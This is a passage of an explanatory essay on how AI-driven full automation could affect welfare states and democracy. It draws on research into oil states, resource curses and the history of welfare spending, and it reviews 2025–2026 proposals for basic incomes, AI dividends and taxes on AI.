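A government that wanted to support its people might not be able to afford it if rivals spent their money on power instead. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that countries which let people take part in government would probably be at a disadvantage, because citizens without jobs would have time to campaign for larger payments and governments would have to keep responding.

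Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe developed the general theory in a 2024 article, *Anarchy as Architect*, which Drago and Laine summarise in The Intelligence Curse. In their theory, states can choose only among societies strong enough to survive, and new technology changes which ones are. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so they favoured a small elite of chariot warriors. Iron was common enough to arm many foot soldiers, and inequality fell.

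An invented example shows how a technology can make a better society possible and still leave people worse off.

| Possible society | Welfare | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, with human workers | 10 | 60 |
| Lean, with human workers | 8 | 80 |
| Generous, with machines | 15 | 90 |
| Harsh, with machines | 2 | 120 |

Suppose a state survives only if it is at least 80% as strong as the strongest possible rival. Before the machines arrive, it needs a strength of 64, so the best society it can choose is the lean one, where welfare is 8. After they arrive, it needs a strength of 96, which only the harsh society reaches, so welfare falls to 2.

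Now suppose that 70% is enough. The state needs 56 before the machines and 84 after them, so it can be generous both times, and welfare rises from 10 to 15. The result depends on how far a state can fall behind before a rival can defeat it. Denmark is much weaker than Germany but can maintain a more generous welfare state because it has allies and its neighbours do not want to invade. Nuclear weapons also let a weaker country deter a stronger one. Competition between states does put pressure on welfare spending, but in recent decades it has left rich countries a lot of room to be generous.

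A standard economic model of conflict shows how two rivals could keep spending heavily on welfare, as one researcher argued at Duvenaud's workshop. Two equally rich states divide their output between arms and everything else, and the winner takes whatever neither has spent on arms. Each state's chance of winning depends on its arms relative to its rival's:

chance of winning = armsʳ ÷ (armsʳ + rival's armsʳ)

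The exponent r measures how decisive a lead in arms is. If the other state does the same, each state's best choice is to spend the share r ÷ (1 + r) of its output on arms, which is half when r is 1 and three-quarters when r is 3.

These shares are much higher than real military budgets, but they don't depend on how rich the two states are. If machines multiplied output by ten, each state would have ten times as much left over for its people. A country that now spends 25% of GDP on welfare could pay for the same support with 2.5% of the larger output.

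The model does not specify who receives what is left over, so a ruler could spend it on palaces. It also treats each year as separate, but a state that spends less on welfare might build more machines, grow faster and pull further ahead. The research organisation RAND has modelled this possibility by tracking rival blocs' AI technology, how widely they use it, and their stock of hardware and capital. Under some conditions the blocs converge, and under others an early lead becomes permanent. In the second case, a government might see any spending on pensions as increasing its risk of defeat.

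Drago and Laine expect the pressure to continue after scarcity ends, because neither rivalry nor greed has a natural limit. They are right that wealth has not ended rivalry. But their argument holds only if the money spent on welfare is decisive, which becomes harder to believe as the cost of supporting people shrinks relative to output.

### Does oil money harm democracy?

If governments respond to people because they need their taxes, governments with oil money should be less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in 2001 with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. The more a country depended on oil exports, the less democratic it tended to be, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He suggested that oil money lets a government keep taxes low, buy support and pay for stronger security forces, and that oil lets a country grow rich without developing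 the educated workforce that pressed for democracy elsewhere.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the result in 2011. Countries with oil differ from countries without it in other ways, and a badly run autocracy may depend on oil because the rest of its economy is weak. So they compared each country with its own past, in some cases as far back as 1800. Countries did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew, and some results linked higher resource income with more democracy. Venezuela, for instance, became a democracy in 1958, when it was already a major oil exporter.

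Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that looking at the long history as a whole obscures a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, so governments had less of it to spend. Many governments then took over their oil industries, and after that, autocracies with a lot of oil were less likely to become democracies. Kevin Tsui, who studied oil discoveries instead of oil income, estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq had, leaves a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after 30 years.

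The evidence since the 1970s fits Drago's argument fairly well, because the effect appears when the money reaches the government. But the evidence mostly shows oil helping autocrats stay in power. There is much less evidence that oil turns rich, established democracies into dictatorships.

### Does it harm schools and services?

Birdsall and Sabot (2000) found in *Natural Resources, Human Capital, and Growth* that resource-rich developing countries invested less in education than other developing countries. They thought families had less reason to pay for schooling, because industries such as oil use a lot of machinery and offer few jobs for people with a moderate education. Governments then tried to placate the poor with programmes that did not make anyone more productive.

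Some studies find that resource-rich countries have less schooling, which resembles the intelligence curse, but the result depends on how researchers measure resources. Jean-Philippe Stijns found in 2006 that countries with more resource wealth per person tended to have more schooling. Many studies instead measured resources as a share of exports or output, which is high in any country that produces little else. Such a country may have bad schools because it is poor rather than because it has resources.

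Studies within one country avoid some of these problems, because the places they compare have the same laws and national government. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels found that Brazilian municipalities that received offshore oil royalties reported spending much more on schools, health and housing, but residents saw little improvement in any of them. In Colombia, Luis Martínez found that extra money from local property taxes improved schooling, health and water supplies, while extra money from oil and other royalties had almost no effect.

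The Colombian result is the best evidence here that governments serve people better when they depend on the taxes those people pay, but it concerns property tax, not taxes on work. Under full automation a state could still bill people for property tax, and they might watch how it spent the money.

### What existed before the money

| Place | Before the oil money | What the government did with it |
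|---|---|---|
| Norway | Votes for all since 1913, national insurance since 1967 | Saved it and spent the return on services |
| Alaska | An elected legislature in an established democracy | Saved part, abolished income tax, paid a dividend |
| Oman | An absolute ruler, three schools in 1970, a rebellion | Built schools and clinics to win support |
| Equatorial Guinea | A dictatorship that had driven perhaps a third of the people abroad | Enriched the president's circle |

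Four cases can't settle the matter, but the pattern fits the research on democracy. Oil strengthened the kind of government already in place. Before the oil money arrived, Norwegian voters had parties, unions and a free press through which to argue about it, while Equatorial Guineans had none of these. Botswana also fits this pattern, since it held competitive elections before its diamond income began and has spent much of that income on schools and roads.

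This should reassure people in rich democracies somewhat, because their institutions would already exist when full automation arrived. It also suggests that rules are easier to write before the money comes. Norway took more than 20 years after finding oil to start saving, and it could safely wait because its other institutions worked. Several proposals for sharing income from AI copy Alaska's dividend, but that dividend depends on yearly votes by a legislature that Alaskans can replace.

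No oil state has yet replaced its soldiers and officials with machines, so none of them tests the security part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Bahrain comes closest, because its rulers recruit many of their police abroad. In 2011 large crowds, mostly from the country's Shia majority, demanded political reform. The government crushed the protests with the help of foreign-born police and troops from Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, and later dissolved the main opposition party. Bahrainis still have free schools and hospitals, but the government could refuse them more political power because it did not depend on them for its police.

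## Proposals of 2025 and 2026 for income without work

Alaska, Norway and the Gulf monarchies have each shared income that their people did not work for. In 2025 and 2026, technology executives, economists and ministers discussed doing the same with income from AI. If machines did all the work, nobody could justify such payments on the grounds that recipients would later work, so the proposals need another reason for paying people.

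### Need

A basic income can be justified solely by the fact that people must eat whether or not anyone will hire them. In *AI, the Future of Work*, written for the Basic Income Earth Network, Mureithi (2026) distinguishes a narrow case for basic income, as a safety net for a time when jobs run short, from a broad one. The broad case is that nobody's security should depend entirely on finding an employer, even when jobs are plentiful.

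The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, began paying every resident citizen roughly $200 a quarter in November 2025, mainly to help with the cost of living. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States finances, partly to make up for its nuclear tests there. The program is one of the first national basic incomes, but $800 a year is too little to live on.

Cost is the main obstacle in a large country. Korinek and Juelfs calculated in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* that $1,000 a month for every American would use up almost all federal revenue. They therefore prefer benefits aimed at the poor while most people earn wages, and a basic income once labour has lost its value. Targeting the poor would then have little point because nearly everyone would need support, and officials find income from capital much harder to check than wages.

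Need can justify a minimum, but it gives people no claim to more as the machines produce more.

### Ownership

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an American Equity Fund to give people a stake in the technology. Each year, large companies would pay 2.5% of their value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. Every adult citizen would receive an equal part of both, which Altman estimated at $13,500 a year within a decade. People could not sell or borrow against future payments.

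Altman later turned from shares in companies to shares in computing power. On a podcast in 2025, he suggested dividing part of the world's AI capacity equally among all eight billion people, who could use, sell or pool their portions. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, says Altman wants people to own a share of the productivity AI generates.

An owner does not have to show that she is poor, willing to work or grateful, and her income grows with the machines' output. She also has more legal protection than a pensioner, because American courts protect shares as property but refused in *Flemming v. Nestor* to do the same for Social Security. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, doubts that this would be enough, and asks what would stop a government from taking the computing power back from people who have no other leverage. Courts could stop it, as long as the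 people who control the machines still obeyed court rulings.

A small version of public ownership is already law. The 2025 tax and spending law that imposed a work requirement on Medicaid also puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 7% annual return, the account would hold about $3,400 when the child turned 18.

Barnett and colleagues think that even a small amount of capital will pay for a comfortable retirement, because full automation would make assets much more valuable. A $25,000 portfolio that grew tenfold and paid out 4% a year would give its owner $10,000 a year, which might buy a lot if machines made most things cheap. But 47% of American families owned no shares, even through a pension plan, according to the survey that Korinek and Juelfs cite, so a rise in share prices would not give them this income. Barnett and colleagues accept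 that people without capital could be in trouble and rely on the welfare state to support them.

### Compensation

Some politicians have suggested giving money to workers harmed by AI. Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that some form of basic income, along with retraining, might be needed to support workers whose industries AI eliminated. In October 2025 the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies, with the proceeds going to workers harmed by the technology.

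The United States has tried something like this for trade. From 1962, Trade Adjustment Assistance gave income and training to workers who could show that they had lost their jobs because of imports. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. It would be harder to prove that AI had caused a loss of work, because a firm can stop hiring graduates without dismissing anyone.

Compensation has the same weakness as a contributory pension. Someone who turned 18 after the last job had gone would be owed nothing because she had never lost a job. Full compensation would also give a former lawyer several times as much as a former cleaner, which would be hard to defend for long once neither could earn anything.

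### Abundance

Elon Musk told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in November 2023 that AI would be able to do everything, and that people could still have jobs for personal satisfaction. He predicted a "universal high income" instead of a basic one. In December 2025 he wrote that there would be no poverty and therefore no need to save. According to Mureithi, he now argues that the government should fund the income to address mass unemployment. He has been much less clear about the size of the payment and the taxes that would fund it than about the result.

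According to the argument from abundance, supporting people will cost almost nothing. Leicht agrees in the abstract but thinks this may not work so neatly in practice. The life of a coal miner in 1900 ought to be cheap today, but nobody can buy it because better, more expensive goods have replaced the ones he used. Services that machines do not improve much also stay expensive. While computing power is scarce, its owners may have more profitable uses for it than making cheap goods for people without jobs.

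Abundance also gives nobody a reason to share. Leicht's example is foreign aid. In 2025 the United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID, although all foreign aid was only about 1% of federal spending and some of it was saving many lives at low cost. Musk led the cost-cutting team that helped to close the agency. The episode is a poor guide to how a democracy would treat its own citizens, because the recipients lived abroad and could not vote in American elections. It better illustrates what happens to people who depend on a rich government and have no influence over it.

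### Participation

Other proposals still tie income to activity. In 2018 the investor Kai-Fu Lee suggested that the government pay a stipend to people who care for others, serve their community or study. In 2020 the economist Daniel Susskind proposed a basic income that recipients would earn by contributing to society outside paid work. Sanders wants a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, which would spread the remaining jobs among more people.

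A government could also make companies hire. Suppose the law required one employee for every $1 million of profit and fined companies $40,000 a year for each missing employee. A company would pay up to $40,000 a year for someone who produced nothing. Korinek and Juelfs note that under such mandates, the wage would depend on the fine and on how pleasant the job was, so companies would have a reason to offer enjoyable jobs.

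Korinek and Juelfs would make benefits conditional on work only if work did some good that the worker overlooks. It might help other people, for instance by holding a community together, or the worker might underrate the value of a daily routine. People disagree widely about how large these effects are, and Korinek and Juelfs suspect that in the long run there are better ways to produce them.

Korinek and Juelfs draw their evidence from people who have stopped working. Losing a job tends to damage people's health, family life and even their children's schooling, while retirement on average makes people happier. Korinek and Juelfs attribute part of the difference to the belief that pensioners have earned their rest. They want governments to say that humanity as a whole has likewise finished its economic task and can retire. This would turn Roosevelt's contributory right into a collective one,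 which people born later would have to inherit, as Van Parijs says they inherit technology.

### Germany's two basic incomes

Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, has made benefits for jobseekers stricter while becoming more open to paying people without jobs. In August 2025 unemployment passed three million for the first time in over a decade, and in response Merz said the benefit system "cannot and will not stay the same", according to Ghana Business News' *Chancellor Merz says welfare ‘cuts’ needed*. He meant the citizen's benefit (*Bürgergeld*), a means-tested payment that cost €46.9 billion in 2024 and went to about 5.5 million people, or roughly €8,500 each.

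That October the coalition agreed to replace it, as the German Federal Government's *Updates for transport infrastructure, pensions and basic income support* explains. The government calls the new benefit "basic income support" in English, which is misleading because the benefit is still means-tested. Under the plan ministers announced, a claimant who missed a second appointment at the job centre would lose 30% of the payment, and one who missed a third appointment would lose all of it. The new benefit was in force by July 2026, according to the German Federal Government's *We are a strong country*. In a hostile newspaper column, *Die neue Grundunsicherheit*, Torsch (2026) complains that the government cannot explain how pushing more cheap labour onto the market fits the state of the economy.

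Merz defended the change without promising that recipients would repay it through future work. He said in the German Federal Government's *We want to convey courage and confidence* that the new benefit was for people "who really need our welfare state". In another speech, reported in the government's *Historic times are testing times*, he said working people should feel that the state was handling their taxes and contributions carefully. The first reason would still hold under full automation, but the second depends on people working.

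Mureithi, citing the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, reports that by November 2026 Merz had also said an actual basic income deserved serious consideration because AI could fundamentally change work. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister and a member of Merz's party, went further and suggested that an unconditional basic income could cushion the disruption. He was still considering the idea in October, according to *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026).

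The two positions are consistent if Merz thinks that people should take jobs while there are jobs. For now he can easily support both. Andrea Nahles, who heads the Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years, less than 2% of all jobs, and to see a similar number of new ones appear. Paying €1,200 a month to about 70 million adults would cost around €1 trillion a year, more than 20 times as much as the old citizen's benefit, though it would replace some existing spending. Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen, a group that campaigns for basic income, wants the payment in place before the labour market breaks down, whereas Merz has tightened the old system first.

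### Why the cost of idleness falls

The main efficiency objection to all these payments is that recipients work less, so the economy produces less. How much this matters depends on the value of the lost work.

OpenResearch, which Altman helped to fund, gave about 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. Mureithi reports that they worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than a comparison group, which is about 70 hours a year. The table shows the value of that lost work at different levels of productivity, assuming that people cut their hours by the same amount at each level.

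| What an hour of work produces | Output lost per person per year | As a share of the $12,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $2,100 | 18% |
| $15 | $1,050 | 9% |
| $1.50 | $105 | 1% |
| Nothing | $0 | 0% |

Korinek and Juelfs go further and ask when a person should stop working altogether. In their model people value both income and free time. Work is worthwhile only if a person's productivity exceeds

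threshold = v′(1) ÷ u′(T − c₀)

where T is the income she would have without working and c₀ is the cost of bare survival. The term u′ is the value to her of one more dollar, which falls as she gets richer, and v′(1) is the value of the first bit of free time she would give up. So the threshold rises with T, because a richer person gains less from extra money while her free time is worth as much as before.

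Suppose survival costs $10,000 a year and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice as much left after paying for survival. If v′(1) is 1, the threshold is T − $10,000. The three people in the table could produce $20,000, $60,000 and $200,000 a year if they did nothing but work.

| Income without work | Threshold | $20,000 worker | $60,000 worker | $200,000 worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
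| $15,000 | $5,000 | Works | Works | Works |
| $40,000 | $30,000 | Stops | Works | Works |
| $110,000 | $100,000 | Stops | Stops | Works |
| $260,000 | $250,000 | Stops | Stops | Stops |

Korinek and Juelfs find the same order when they ask how a society should divide work to maximize total welfare. Nebraska's Medicaid rules and Merz's job-centre penalties reverse this order by putting the most pressure on people with poor prospects.

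They acknowledge that the result is an ideal. Their imaginary planner gives everybody the same income and still gets the most productive people to work, which leaves those people worse off than the idle. A real government would have to pay the most productive people more. The model also has no taxpayers who resent supporting others. It shows that making unproductive people work is wasteful, but it cannot show that voters would agree to stop requiring them to work.

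Some people enjoy work enough that they should keep doing it even if they produce nothing. They may be a minority, since a Gallup survey that Korinek and Juelfs cite found that about 65% of American employees were not engaged in their work.

Payments without work conditions also raise the wages of people who still have jobs, since employers have to compete harder for fewer workers. Cutting benefits lowers them, and Korinek and Juelfs suggest that this is partly why cuts appeal to owners of capital.

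The efficiency objection would still apply under full automation. The government would have to tax the owners of machines, who might then build fewer of them, and that could matter far more than 70 hours of a person's labour.

### Who pays when wages disappear

Pasi Moisio, a research professor at Finland's national health and welfare institute, sees a contradiction in many basic income plans, whose supporters argue that work is disappearing but propose to fund the scheme largely by taxing work. In *Tekoälymurros taisi tappaa haaveet perustulosta* (roughly, "AI may have killed the dream of basic income"), a 2026 article in the Finnish magazine Demokraatti, he explains that wages fund most of the welfare state and that even value added tax comes largely from people spending their pay.

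The table tests his objection on a basic income of $15,000 per adult. The column for today uses round figures close to the American ones, and the other assumes output has grown tenfold while wages have collapsed.

| Per adult | Today | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Wages | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| Income from capital | $40,000 | $990,000 |
| Tax rate needed if only wages pay | 25% | 150% |
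| Tax rate needed if only capital pays | 37.5% | 1.5% |

Moisio is right that full automation would make plans funded by taxes on wages impossible. Taxing capital instead would become easy, at least on paper. Even a basic income that had grown with output to $150,000 would need a tax rate of only about 15%. The transition would be harder, because wages would begin to fall before capital income had grown much.

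One solution Moisio sees is a citizen's dividend, a share of the wealth that technology produces, which could be funded from company profits, natural resources or data. He mentions a South Korean presidential adviser who alarmed the stock market by suggesting that surplus taxes from AI companies be shared out. Moisio also thinks the upheaval is smaller than people say, since long-run statistics show a surprisingly stable labour market.

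In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn from each use of their models. It might pay for retraining but not for an income for all. Giving 270 million American adults $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion, and AI companies would need revenue of $108 trillion, more than three times the size of the American economy, for a 3% tax to raise that much.

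A tax on AI companies could also miss most of the gains from AI. Bruenig argues that AI companies are unlikely to take a huge share of national income, because customers can switch easily among about 650 models and some of the best are free to run. If he is right, the gains will go to customers as lower prices and to other businesses as higher profits. He would use ordinary tools such as broad taxes, public ownership and special taxes on industries that become too profitable. Korinek and Juelfs recommend taxing land, since its owners cannot move it or make less of it.

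Countries without AI companies of their own would find it harder to raise the money. They could tax the use of AI within their borders, as *Position* proposes, or tax local land and local profits, but they could not easily tax the owners of data centres abroad. Leicht points out that existing welfare states have no way of sharing wealth between countries.

### Did wealth or power build the welfare state?

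Barnett and colleagues expect the rich to keep paying because social spending has grown along with national income for a century. They see no sign that a much richer world would reverse this. Leicht finds it hard to argue with such a steady trend but asks what caused it. If governments paid because workers could strike or revolt, the trend could end when workers can no longer do so.

The early history suggests that political power mattered more than national wealth in the growth of state welfare. Germany introduced sickness insurance in 1883 and pensions in 1889, when it was poorer than Britain, because Chancellor Otto von Bismarck wanted to draw workers away from the socialists. Britain had no state pension until 1908, and the United States, by then richer than either, had no national pension until 1935.

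South Korea is a clearer test. Its income per person multiplied under mostly authoritarian governments, yet in 1990, three years after free elections began, it spent less than 3% of GDP on social programmes. It now spends about 15%. Wealth clearly made this increase possible, but it had not led the authoritarian governments to spend much on welfare. In *Growing Public* (2004), the economic historian Peter Lindert found that the typical rich country spent less than 1% of its income on social transfers in 1910. He attributed the later growth to the spread of the vote, ageing populations and rising incomes.

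More recent decades count against the idea that workers' bargaining power sustains welfare spending. Across the OECD, union membership fell from about 30% of employees in 1985 to 16% in 2018, while average social spending rose from about 17% of GDP in 1990 to 21% in 2024. Leicht concedes that redistribution also grew as armies became smaller and more technical, which should have made ordinary people less threatening to their rulers. However, most of the new money went to pensions and health care, and so to aging voters.

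Barnett and colleagues' favourite precedent is child labour. Machines made families rich enough to do without their children's wages, and society came to see childhood as a time for school and play. The economist Carolyn Moehling found in 1999 that American laws against child labour contributed little to its decline, which supports their argument. Children gained even though they had no votes or unions, but their parents loved them and decided how to spend the family's money. Without jobs, most adults would depend on people who had no such attachment to them.

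So wealth alone is a weak guarantee, and the power to strike may matter less than Leicht fears. The vote seems to have mattered most, and full automation would not directly abolish it. Social spending could also fall sharply as a share of the economy and still leave people better off. If output rose tenfold and social spending fell from 20% of output to 5%, recipients would have two and a half times as much as before.

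### Dividing a sum that nobody can enlarge

Duvenaud worries about people's incomes depending entirely on their share of government transfers. A worker who wants more money today can take a better job, which usually adds to what the economy produces. A person who lives on transfers can get more only by persuading the government to give her a larger share, and if nothing she does affects the total, that leaves less for others.

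Majority voting makes such contests unstable. Suppose pensioners, parents and everyone else are three groups of equal size with $90 billion to divide, and each group votes for whichever plan gives it more.

| Plan | Pensioners | Parents | Others | Who prefers it to the plan above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 30 | 30 | 30 | – |
| A | 45 | 45 | 0 | Pensioners and parents |
| B | 50 | 0 | 40 | Pensioners and others |
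| C | 0 | 45 | 45 | Parents and others |

Every plan loses to some other plan, so the groups could keep fighting forever. Democracies already face this problem when they set taxes and benefits, and they mostly avoid chaos through parties, constitutions and habit. Growth would also help, because if the total doubled to $180 billion, pensioners would get $36 billion instead of $30 billion even if their share fell from a third to a fifth.

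Leicht expects existing institutions to cope fairly well just after full automation, because laws and attitudes change slowly, but he thinks this protection would eventually fail. Today's taxpayers can imagine losing their own jobs, and most know what it is like to work. The few people who still ran things after full automation would have less and less in common with everyone else, and might come to see them as freeloaders. Cuts would then come gradually, and people without leverage could not reverse them. Leicht has little direct evidence for this forecast, but he does not think it needs to be certain to justify acting on it. If the damage appeared only after decades, it would be too late to rebuild the institutions, so he would slow automation to the pace at which governments can adapt.

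One way to prepare would be to fix each person's payment in advance as an equal share of some total, as Altman's fund would do with the value of companies. This would leave the groups much less to fight over. Alaska's dividend formula was such a rule, but legislators have set it aside every year since 2016. A constitutional rule would be harder to ignore, though somebody would still have to enforce it.
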